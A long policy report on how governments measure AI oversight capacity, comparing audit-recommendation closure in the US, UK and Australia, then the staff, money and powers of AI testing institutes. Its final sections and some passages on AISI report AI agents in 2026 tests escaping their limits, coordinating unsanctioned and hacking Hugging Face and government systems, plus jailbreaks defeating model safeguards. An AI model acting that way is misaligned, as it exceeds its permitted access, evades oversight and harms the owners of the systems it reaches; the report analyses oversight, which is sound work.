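GAO itself decides whether an agency has carried out GAO's recommendations. According to GAO (2009), a report on its recommendations to the Defense Department, staff update the status of each recommendation at least once a year. They may interview officials, collect documents, search agency databases or ask the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. A senior executive and GAO's quality office then review every recommendation that staff report as implemented.

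A recommendation stays open while the agency might still act, is planning to act, or has done only part of the job. GAO closes it as implemented when the agency has done what was asked or something else that meets the recommendation's intent. GAO closes it as not implemented when the agency has no intention of acting or GAO decides that circumstances have made the recommendation invalid. Accepting alternatives is sensible, because an agency may find a better solution than the auditors had in mind, but it leaves a good deal to judgement.

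Agencies must tell Congress within 180 days of a report what they have done about its recommendations, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*. GAO posts the status of each recommendation in a public database, usually with a paragraph giving its reasons, so outsiders can judge a closure for themselves.

By January 2026 agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO issued five years earlier, according to Legis1, a US legislative news site. GAO's *Recommendations* page gives about 75% over four years. The higher figure is not evidence of improvement, because GAO moved to a five-year window in its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, which gives agencies an extra year to finish. The average also hides cases like NASA, which made no progress in a year on any of its four priority recommendations, on matters such as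 cybersecurity and the cost of its Moon programme.

### Britain's two procedures

The NAO publishes a tracker of the recommendations it has made since 2019. *Request for information about NAO Recommendations Tracker* (2024), a freedom-of-information reply, describes how its staff update it. Every March and September they send each audited body a spreadsheet, and the body chooses a status for each recommendation from a fixed list. The auditors then ask for "some evidence", often over several calls and emails, before filling in a column headed "NAO confirmation".

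The latest figures, in the National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), cover 1,716 recommendations made in the six years to March 2025. Government bodies had implemented 1,178 of them, or 69%, up from 60% the previous year, and were still working on 401. The increase could come from real work or from departments filling in their spreadsheets more fully, and we can't tell which from the total.

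Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has less control over its recommendations. Departments reply to each one in a document called a Treasury Minute, set their own target dates, and later report their own progress. HM Treasury notes that the committee can recall the official in charge if it is dissatisfied. The 22nd edition of HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* still covered recommendations from the 2017–19 session.

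Agencies in Washington took five years to complete 77% of their auditors' recommendations, while the UK completed 76% of those in its AI plan in one. Some difference is natural, because auditors' recommendations are often unwelcome and the UK government commissioned the AI plan itself. But the faster pace could also mean that the plan's recommendations were easier or that the test for "met" was looser.

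### Ten recommendations to the Pentagon

In March 2022 GAO made seven recommendations on how the US Defense Department planned and tracked its AI work, and the department agreed with all of them. In December 2023 GAO made three more on the AI workforce, and the department agreed only in part. For each recommendation, the table shows what GAO accepted or what was still missing.

| What GAO asked for | Year | Status | What GAO accepted, or what is missing |
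|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AI strategies in future | 2022 | Closed, implemented | New strategy, November 2023 |
| Procedures for reviewing the strategy | 2022 | Closed, implemented | Guidance describing an annual review |
| Roadmap for an inventory of AI projects | 2022 | Closed, implemented | Roadmap sent to the White House budget office |
| Defined outcomes and performance indicators | 2022 | Closed, implemented | Goals in the strategy, and a process for developing indicators |
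| Roadmap for a shared AI development platform | 2022 | Closed, implemented | Roadmap, then replacements for the platform |
| Common AI terms | 2022 | Closed, implemented | Memo, September 2023 |
| Defined roles across the department | 2022 | Open | Charter issued, directive unpublished |
| Someone responsible for identifying the AI workforce | 2023 | Open | Plan only |
| Timeline for identifying it | 2023 | Open | Plan only, and more funding needed |
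| Consistent workforce plans | 2023 | Open, partially addressed | Terms still differ between plans |

GAO complained in 2022 that nine existing strategy documents lacked full descriptions of resources, investments and risks. It closed the recommendation because the 2023 strategy included the four principles of GAO's own AI accountability framework (data, governance, performance and monitoring), which GAO wrote "overlap" with the features of a comprehensive strategy. Its published reasons do not mention resources, investments or risks, so a reader can't tell whether GAO's staff checked for them.

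The item on performance indicators has a similar weakness. GAO closed it after the department promised in its strategy to establish indicators and issued guidance on developing them. The closure therefore shows that a process existed, but not that anyone was measuring performance.

The recommendation on common terms is the clearest case of one that was closed without having its intended effect. GAO closed it after accepting a September 2023 memo that told the department to use shared vocabulary. In a separate entry on the workforce, GAO cites what appears to be the same memo but says the department's plans still use inconsistent terms. Both entries are correct, because GAO's 2022 recommendation was for the department to issue guidance, which it did, though its planners did not fully follow it.

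The department stopped supporting the shared development platform and told GAO in September 2025 that users had adopted other tools instead. GAO decided that this met the intent of the recommendation and closed it as implemented. Under its own definitions, GAO could perhaps have closed it as not implemented, on the grounds that the recommendation no longer applied. Either label is defensible, but the implementation rate rises only when a recommendation is closed as implemented.

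GAO's October 2026 audit found that three of ten posts were filled in the responsible AI office and that a council had lapsed for months. These findings don't make the earlier closures wrong, because GAO had asked for better plans in 2022 and got them. But anyone who took six closures out of seven as a sign that the Pentagon could oversee its AI would have been badly misled.

The three workforce recommendations, which are the closest to evaluation talent, are all still open. They also mostly require paperwork, so the ease of producing documents can't fully explain which recommendations get closed. The open recommendations all need many parts of the department to agree on something, and one also needs more money. The recommendation on defining roles has the same difficulty, and officials now expect to finish it in April 2027, five years after GAO made it.

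GAO issued a new recommendation about the lapsed council and left the old ones closed. Its two October recommendations lowered the share implemented across the three audits from 6 of 10 to 6 of 12. An audit office that keeps looking for problems lowers the rate by adding recommendations, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that agencies have lost capacity.

### A letter about the skills gap

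In the UK, the Public Accounts Committee published a report on AI in government in March 2025. In May 2026 Emran Mian, the most senior official at DSIT, wrote to the committee about six of its recommendations. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), an online summary of the letter, DSIT treated the recommendation on the digital skills gap as completed on 11 May, when it sent the committee an update.

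HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) records the recommendation that DSIT and the Cabinet Office should "write to the committee" to explain how their reforms would close the gap and by when, how they would monitor the reforms, and how they would report progress. The committee received a letter, so DSIT met the recommendation as worded, though about six weeks later than its own target of March.

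The committee was not satisfied, and its chair wrote back in mid-June (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). Mian (2026) replied on 14 July. The reply covers much the same ground as the original recommendation, including how the reforms form a coherent plan and how the government will measure and report progress. Mian describes the subject as "progress on implementing recommendation 3", two months after DSIT had counted it as complete.

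Mian also said that digital, data and cyber specialists made up about 5% of the civil service, against a goal of 10% by 2030. The government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills, and its digital workforce strategy was still to come.

The May update did report some progress. Beyond the Vote's summary reports that 36 organisations had adopted a pay framework meant to attract specialists, and that a training scheme had drawn 10,000 learners in three months, 1,132 of whom earned certificates. It also reports that the main obstacle is that the central digital team does not control whom departments hire or what they pay. A letter from that team could not have closed the gap, which is a good reason not to count a letter as closing it.

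In the May letter, DSIT delayed the other five recommendations. Three moved from January to September or autumn 2026, including one on measuring the cost of outdated systems and one on buying AI. The other two, which called only for the Cabinet Office to consider doing something, moved from June to December.

The same committee has also challenged closures of recommendations from an earlier report on digital suppliers. In June 2026 its chair wrote to both departments that MPs were "not yet reassured" that recommendations marked as closed had been fully addressed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). MPs can ask such questions because they have a list of what the departments say is finished.

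### Australia's return visits

The best measurements of false completion come from Australia, where agencies close audit recommendations themselves. Typically, officials write a closure report for the agency's own audit committee. In an annual survey by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), agencies report implementing over 75% of ANAO's recommendations within 24 months.

Since 2019, ANAO auditors have also checked a selection of agencies, choosing recommendations old enough for the agencies to have finished and judging from the records whether each was fully, largely or partly implemented, or not implemented. They found that about a quarter of the recommendations agencies described as implemented were only partly implemented or not implemented. If the same proportion applied to the survey, the true two-year rate would be about 56%.

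The seventh of these audits covered 25 recommendations to two agencies that serve Indigenous Australians. The National Indigenous Australians Agency reported that it had fully implemented all 11 audit recommendations it had received. The auditors found that it had fully implemented four, largely implemented one and partly implemented six. Counting the largely implemented recommendation as complete, the completion rate was 45%.

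The agency's closure reports help explain the difference. One report had no supporting evidence, and ten never reached its audit and risk committee, which still noted the closure of all 11 recommendations. The agency was more accurate about ten recommendations from parliamentary committees, for which it had no formal closure process. It described two as fully implemented and one as partly implemented, and the auditors agreed.

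Indigenous Business Australia, the other agency, said it had implemented all four of its recommendations. The auditors found that it had fully implemented three and largely implemented one. The agency's audit committee had started asking for evidence in September 2022, and from then on the agency prepared closure reports and closed items effectively. Asking for evidence is the obvious explanation, though four recommendations are too few to prove that it made the difference.

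The two agencies described 17 recommendations as fully implemented, but six of them (35%) were only partly implemented. With so few items, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 59%, a range that includes ANAO's figure of a quarter. ANAO does not choose agencies at random, and in this case it was responding to known shortcomings in Indigenous affairs, which may have raised the 35% figure. But Australian agencies know that auditors may come back, which should make them more careful than departments that assess their own AI plans.

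The earlier audits found similar problems. ANAO judged that the Defence department had not implemented seven of 32 agreed recommendations at all. The department had counted some written replies to Parliament as action. In an audit of four other bodies, including the agriculture and infrastructure departments, ANAO reported that none could show it had effectively implemented every recommendation it had agreed to.

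If a quarter of the 38 items counted as complete in the UK's AI plan failed a check, as in Australia, 28 or 29 would pass and the completion rate would be about 57%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has checked the items.

### Checks in other countries

Similar checks elsewhere are rarer and less systematic. In 2018 the NAO reviewed what happened after government-funded public inquiries. Rutter (2018) reported in Civil Service World that the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Justice had failed to act on recommendations they had agreed to implement, and that no central body made sure departments followed up.

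In the United States, a 2019 law generally requires agencies to report which audit recommendations they have not implemented, so outsiders can compare an agency's list with its auditor's. The health department counted 454 recommendations from its inspector general that had been open for more than a year, while the inspector general counted 486. Officials said the other 32 were addressed to states or to organisations that receive grants. POGO's *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations* considered this explanation insufficient, since the law requires the status of each recommendation. The 7% gap is smaller than Australia's, but it mostly reflects a dispute over which items belong on the list, so it is poor evidence of how often agencies wrongly report recommendations as complete.

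Queensland's state auditors accept officials' own reports of progress. They asked 79 public bodies to assess how far they had carried out 362 recommendations, according to the Queensland Parliament. The bodies reported the least progress on planning, followed by information systems and data, and then workforce capability. Governments need all three to oversee AI. Officials had little reason to exaggerate their failures, so this pattern is probably real even if the bodies overstated their total progress.

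### The case for audit closures

Even with these faults, closure by an auditor is a stricter test than a department's own report that it has finished. In August 2024, the Pentagon told GAO that it had finished a new workforce plan and aligned it better with its other strategies. On a self-reported scorecard, it could have marked that item complete. GAO's staff read the plan and found useful pilot schemes for hiring AI specialists, but they kept the recommendation open because the plan still used inconsistent terms.

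Some closed recommendations also changed what governments do. After several years of findings from the National Audit Office (NAO), the Environment Agency reformed how it valued its assets. This gave it better information on flood defences and let it advise the public better on flood risk. The NAO could check the result directly, and it removed the qualification (a formal warning) from the agency's accounts.

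Auditors' advice seems to have helped with energy subsidies. The NAO had published lessons from the fraud in Britain's pandemic support schemes, and the government used them when it designed help with energy bills. Officials estimated that 0.7% of the energy payments were fraudulent or mistaken, compared with 4.6% for pandemic business grants. The NAO accepts that the two figures are not exactly comparable, and energy companies may be harder to defraud than a grant scheme, but the difference is large.

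These examples come from the NAO's own account of its influence, and audit offices also have an interest in high implementation rates. GAO uses its rate to measure its own performance, so closing a recommendation helps both the agency and the auditor. Auditors can therefore be tempted to close recommendations too readily, or to recommend things that are easy to do. GAO's internal review of closures guards against the premature closures, but not obviously against the easy recommendations.

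### What makes a count more trustworthy

The table compares how the five systems work.

| System | Who marks the item | Proof | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | The auditor, with internal review | Documents, interviews and databases, with reasons published | 77% of recommendations issued five years earlier |
| NAO | The audited body, with the auditor's confirmation | "Some evidence" | 69% of those from the six years to March 2025 |
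| Public Accounts Committee | The department | Its own progress report, which MPs can challenge | Not a single rate, reported item by item |
| ANAO | The audited body, with later checks on a sample | Closure reports of varying quality | Over 75% reported within 24 months |
| Queensland | The audited body | Self-assessment | Not a single rate |

Returning to check closed recommendations is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it is the only one that measures how often the others fail. It also gives officials a reason to be honest about every closure, since they don't know which ones will be checked. Only Australia does this regularly. GAO would benefit from it too, because its Pentagon entries show that even a careful auditor can close a recommendation based on a document.

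An auditor should also publish its reasons for closing a recommendation, so that others can check them. Anyone can see that GAO closed the item on AI terms because of a memo, and can then look for signs that people followed it. They couldn't do this if GAO had only marked the item "met". The wording of a recommendation matters as much as the proof required to close it. The committee requested a letter, which could not have shown whether staffing had improved under any closing procedure. It could instead have asked DSIT to report the number of digital posts filled each quarter, and kept the item open until the share of specialists reached an agreed level.

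A completion rate should also track recommendations of the same age, as GAO's does. The NAO's pool combines recommendations from 2019 with others from early 2025 that departments had barely had time to carry out. The UK's AI plan likewise mixed items that were due with items that were not yet due.

The AI plan's dashboard lacks the most important of these features, since the departments that do the work also decide when it is finished. Adding an outside check would not take long. ANAO examined 25 recommendations at two agencies in a single audit, and the UK has 38 to check. The UK's 38 are spread over more departments, though, and the break-up of DSIT has left some with new owners.

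## Staff, money and legal powers of the bodies that test AI

Most governments that test AI models have set up a public body to do it. Outsiders can check the body's headcount, its budget, which models it has tested, and whether it has a legal right to see developers' models. These facts don't prove that the testers are good at their work, but they are a more direct measure of safety oversight and evaluation talent than a dashboard label or a closed audit recommendation.

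The UK's AISI has many testers but no legal powers. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has had its extensive powers for only a few months. The US body, CAISI, has published several evaluations, but other parts of the government hold the power to act on them.

### Staff and money in Britain

The UK offers the strongest case for counting recommendations, because Clifford's recommendations 20 and 23, on headhunting and support for AISI, led to new staff and new work. According to the UK government, by January 2026 the new hiring team had taken AISI past 100 technical staff, and the institute had tested 30 frontier models and had £240 million in funding. Its researchers also had ten peer-reviewed papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting. Several other national institutes use Inspect,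 AISI's free testing software, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Some of the credit belongs to decisions made before Clifford's plan came out. In 2024, AISI approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, because it wanted to recruit some of the most sought-after people in their fields, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

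The figure of "over 100" staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is vague. The government used it for technical staff in one passage and for researchers in another. AISI's website gives the same figure, but it still describes AISI as part of DSIT, the department Burnham abolished in July, so the headcount may be out of date too. If AISI had 110 technical staff, lost 30 and hired 25, it could still report "over 100" despite losing more than a quarter of its original technical staff.

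HM Treasury announced the further £120 million on 24 October 2026, ahead of the Budget, so AISI has had little time to spend any of it.

Money and headcount also measure different things. The Spending Review behind the £240 million set day-to-day budgets for three years. If 100 technical staff each cost £300,000 a year, they would use £90 million over that period. Much of the rest presumably pays for other staff, research grants and computing power. Computing power affects the quality of tests. In July AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper tests can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A body could therefore double the number of models it tests by running worse tests.

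The publicly reported number of models AISI has tested has barely changed. AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, drew on tests of over 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That is about 15 a year. The figure was 30 in January, and the AI minister, Narayan, again said "over 30" in answer to a question in Parliament in April. AISI has since published work on newer models, so the true total is almost certainly higher.

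### After a bad result

When AISI finds a weakness in a model, it tells the developer and suggests a fix. Narayan says AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities by March 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it found dozens before release.

The best public sign that AI safeguards are improving comes from the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, or about 40-fold, between one generation of models and the next.

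AISI probably deserves some of the credit because it worked with companies on their safeguards, but developers also have their own testers, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. AISI's testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined.

Developers do not have to act on AISI's findings. A developer could release a model unchanged, and the public might not hear about it.

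### Access by consent

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. An MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers would give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them. That approach is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it does little about a dangerous model that nobody has released.

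In September 2026 AISI lost reliable access to the newest American models for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. During that time AISI had the same budget and roughly the same staff, and the UK's completion rate was still 76%. This is probably the clearest example of a government losing capacity without any published number changing.

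The AI Security Institute (AISI) can still download and test open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers who had only open models would therefore be about half a year behind the frontier, and could test each model only after the public had it.

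### The autumn argument over AISI's role

In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. MPs had begun asking much the same question.

The fullest case for change is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). The MPs call AISI's work invaluable but point out that AISI is not a regulator. They argue that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that developers disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

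They identify ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no legal power to obtain access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. None of these three is on Clifford's list.

*Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain. Ministers have become less dismissive since Clark's answer. In a letter the same month, Narayan (2026) told the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves a law possible but commits the government to nothing.

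Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, instead want AISI to rely less on early access to models, which they accept it can no longer take for granted. It could lead research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done, and help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers. They also warn against overstretching the technical staff. Their plan would protect AISI's expertise if developers withdrew access again, but it would leave nobody in the UK government testing the most capable models before release.

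The disagreement is mostly about how legal powers would affect cooperation. Developers may share more with scientists than with inspectors, and a law might make them reluctant to volunteer more than it requires. The business committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. A British law could set conditions for selling in Britain, but in September it would have left American companies to choose between the demands of two governments.

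Cooperation, however, can stop at short notice for reasons unrelated to AISI's conduct, as has already happened. Bank supervisors have strong legal powers and still get a good deal of informal help from banks. A right of access that AISI rarely used would do little harm to goodwill, and AISI could fall back on it if cooperation stopped. It would not have settled the matter in September, but it would have made it harder to refuse the UK.

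If AISI gained greater powers, it would also need to answer to Parliament more promptly. In September, the Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July. AISI appeared at the committee's hearing on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). At the hearing, MPs also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI.

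### The directors' letter of 29 November

AISI's two directors then raised the alarm themselves, writing to Burnham on a Sunday (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, and said he would publish it that afternoon. Byrne (2026), who chairs the business committee, posted a transcript of his exchange with Burnham in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

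In the first passage, the directors write that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the second, they conclude, again stressing their uncertainty, that if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people's means of controlling it, and that serious harm could follow.

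Burnham responded with four principles. Humans must keep control of AI at every level. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, possibly working inside AI companies, should check how well developers manage those risks. And governments should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from bad actors. He called the principles the start of a conversation, ahead of the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. If Parliament put the second and third principles into law, they would do much to close the gaps the committee found.

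The speed of the exchange matters for measuring capacity. A warning from the testers reached the prime minister within a day and became public the day after. Ball hoped AISI would gain this sort of access from its move to the centre of government.

The letter also shows a problem with measuring progress against a fixed list. Clifford wrote his 50 recommendations in 2024, and the number completed doesn't reflect how much harder the job has become since. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, was already worried in May about "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If models improve faster than the testers do, a government can fall behind even if it meets all its commitments.

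### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year. AISI's £240 million over three years is £80 million a year, roughly ten times as much. The comparison is rough because the American figure is older and because CAISI's budget may understate what it can do, since it can call on other agencies with deep technical staffs.

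The Wilson Center lists three recent CAISI publications. Two evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and the third, made jointly with AISI, is a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. All three models come from Chinese companies. The reviewers reasonably treat several publications as better evidence of a working evaluation body than a single report. But anyone can download the weights of at least the first two models, so testing them shows CAISI's skill but not whether it can get access to unreleased American models.

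The Wilson Center suggests that the lack of public evidence on how agencies use these results may reflect confusion within the AI industry about the value of benchmarks. That confusion could make purchasing officers hesitate to rely on a score. Some agencies may also use the findings in classified work. In either case, outside observers can follow the results chain only as far as the output.

The US government can act on a bad result, but not through CAISI. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners reported jailbreaks that undermined the company's controls on one of its systems, the administration imposed a temporary export control limiting access for non-Americans. The White House request that interrupted AISI's access in September also implies that US agencies review unreleased models, which would be more extensive oversight than CAISI's publications suggest.

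The Wilson Center's count, with its 33 unverifiable recommendations, is a poor measure of American capacity, some of which may lie in national security work.

### Brussels and the 27 capitals

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers that AISI lacks. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations, with access that may extend to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell a developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge whether the Commission's AI Office can use them well.

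The EU AI Office's headcount is hard to compare with AISI's. The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, but that total includes lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as technical specialists.

The Act also requires each of the 27 member states to name national authorities, which mostly oversee AI in use, such as systems for hiring staff or assessing loans. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and most states missed it. Spain had created a dedicated agency before the Act came into force, and Denmark passed its law in May 2025. Italy named its digital and cybersecurity agencies as its authorities in a law that took effect in October, two months late.

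A member state can name an authority with a clause in a law, but the EU AI Act also requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. Member states must report to the Commission on their authorities' funding and staff every two years, and the first reports were due on the same day that states had to name their authorities. The Act does not require them to publish these reports, so outsiders can count the authorities that exist far more easily than the ones that have staff. A scorecard of "authorities named" would reach 27 out of 27 well before the EU had 27 working regulators.

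### Younger institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say ten other countries have institutes like AISI. Most of these institutes are small and new, and many of their staff and funding figures are what governments have promised, not what is in place.

Canada announced C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in November 2024. A bill that would have put legal duties on AI developers died in Parliament two months later. Australia announced A$29.9 million for an institute in late 2025. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, staff from the two institutes were working together under a new agreement by May 2026. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, and in December 2025 the government set a long-term goal of about 200 staff, with the British institute as its model. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties.

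South Korea has stronger legal powers. Its institute is part of a state research centre for electronics, and since January 2026 the country's AI Basic Act has let the science ministry investigate companies and order them to correct violations. But the Act caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000, which is too little to worry a frontier developer.

France instead set up its institute as a partnership of existing public bodies, with no legal identity of its own. Its testers work for those bodies, so a headcount for the institute would be a poor measure of its testing capacity.

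| Body | Staff and money | Can it compel access? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Over 100 technical staff; £240 million allocated; £120 million more planned | No | Suggests fixes to the developer and can warn ministers |
| US: CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | No | Publishes some findings; other agencies can use export controls |
| EU: AI Office | About 140 staff of all kinds planned in 2024 | Yes, since August 2026 | The Commission can require changes, restrict a model or fine its developer |
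| South Korea | Housed in a state research centre | The science ministry can investigate | The ministry can order corrections, with small fines |
| Japan | About 200 staff planned | No | Advice |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | No | Advice |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | No | Advice |

Of the seven bodies, AISI is strongest in staff and money, and the AI Office in legal powers. Their ranking would depend almost entirely on which column counted most. If each body were scored on its weakest column, AISI would do badly because of the legal powers it lacks, and the AI Office might do badly too if it has few experienced testers.

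### Do completion rates and capacity move together?

Only the UK and the US have completion rates to compare with this evidence. The UK has completed 76% of its recommendations, and the US has completed 7%, or 59% including partly implemented items, by the Wilson Center's count. The UK also has the larger known testing budget, so it ranks ahead of the US on both completion rate and money.

Britain has the higher completion rate, but the US has more power to make developers act. American officials restricted foreign access to one model and, with a request, cut off Britain's early access to several others. British officials could do neither. The UK also assessed its own list, while outsiders assessed the American one, so even the match between completion rates and funding could result from the different methods.

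The other governments have no rate to compare. India, which reports quantities instead, has built its safety institute as a network of academic partners.

Changes within a country over time are more revealing. Since January, the UK's AISI has been promised 50% more money and gained a place at the centre of government. It has also lost a chief technology officer and, for 17 days, its early access to American models. The UK's published rate stayed at 76% throughout. In the US, the testing body continued under a new name after Biden's order, which had a perfect score, ended.

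Recommendations 20 and 23 were a better guide to Britain's capacity to test AI than the total of 38 completed recommendations. Both contributed to a team that carries out tests, while the total also counts recommendations on chest X-rays, data centres and apprenticeships.

### Why the numbers can't settle it

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. With two countries it is always 1 or −1, because a straight line passes through any two points. With three countries, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six.

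Suppose that Britain and the ten other countries with institutes all published comparable completion rates, and that somebody agreed on a capacity score for each. With 11 countries, the correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to pass the usual test, in which chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 5% of the time. A standard approximation gives the number of countries needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r:

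n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

Detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 (a Fisher z of about 0.55) would take 29 countries, more than twice as many as have institutes that test AI. Even with that many, a correlation could arise simply because rich, well-run governments tend both to complete their recommendations and to hire good scientists. Following each country for several years would help, but most of the institutes are too new.

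Differences in pay make it harder to work out from a testing body's budget how many people it can employ. The same money buys different numbers of testers in London, Tokyo and Ottawa, and pay also varies widely within a single institute. At the AI Security Institute (AISI), the post of *Chief Research Officer* was advertised at £230,000 to £240,000 a year and that of *Director AISI* at £100,000 to £162,500. The government will evidently pay a scientist more than a manager when it has to, which is encouraging for recruiting evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's salaries are still below the private sector's.

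Turnover also makes a headcount misleading, because a new recruit and a tester with three years' experience each count as one. AISI's leadership changes are public. Ollie Ilott, a former director, moved to DSIT as its interim head of AI, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director, and de Zoete and Burnikell now run the institute. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

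These moves may not have done much harm. Leung stayed as vice-chair, and Ilott brought knowledge of testing to the department that made AI policy. But an institute without legal powers relies on personal trust between its leaders and the developers, and every new director has to rebuild some of it. AISI's public accounts of itself omit the figure that would matter most, the share of ordinary testers who leave each year.

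Hiring rules could add to the turnover. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* says departments may hire specialists without an open competition in fields such as AI, where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". Those exceptions are time-limited, so an institute that relied on them would have to replace or reappoint some of its best people every few years.

Secrecy may be the hardest problem to fix. AISI publishes how many models it has tested but not what share it saw before release, and a government can't responsibly describe a vulnerability before the developer has fixed it. Even less is public about American reviews of unreleased models. A country that does extensive testing in secret would therefore look weaker on a public measure than one that does less but publishes all of it.

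AISI disclosed in August that AI agents had behaved in unsanctioned ways during its own cyber tests (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

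## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed

An unplanned emergency is the best test of readiness. Several occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested accessed real computer systems that their operators had not meant them to access. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no supervision. Governments had to find out what had happened, judge how serious it was and decide what to do.

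### What governments were dealing with

In July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of their test, coordinating on an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that the agents stole confidential information. In separate incidents, test environments accidentally gave models from Anthropic and Meta access to real systems. AISI also had an incident in July.

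Government systems may also have been affected. Reports in September named one in Australia, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that agents had "accessed government systems", though its summary does not identify the systems.

The AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave Britain's fullest official account of the incidents on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update*. All the cases it covers arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Agents got round technical controls, and in one case hundreds of them coordinated over several days.

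Narayan said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. Narayan also said that every affected organisation had met its own country's cyber security standards. Both claims can be true, since the first presumably concerns the people running the tests and the second the people whose systems the agents reached. But if an organisation can meet the standards and still get hacked, the number of organisations that comply is a poor guide to how many are safe from AI agents.

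### Four months in Britain

Narayan had attended Cabinet as AI minister only since 20 July, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after serving as a junior minister at DSIT. That gave the government some continuity while it was breaking up the department. The committee also found that many regulators deal with some of the harms AI can cause, but no single body coordinates them. A company that wanted to report an escaped agent would have had no obvious body to contact.

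Narayan attributed the reports of the incidents to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which had built the models or run the tests. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the government could count on such openness. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether they were adequate. She also asked about the government's talks with developers on containment, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

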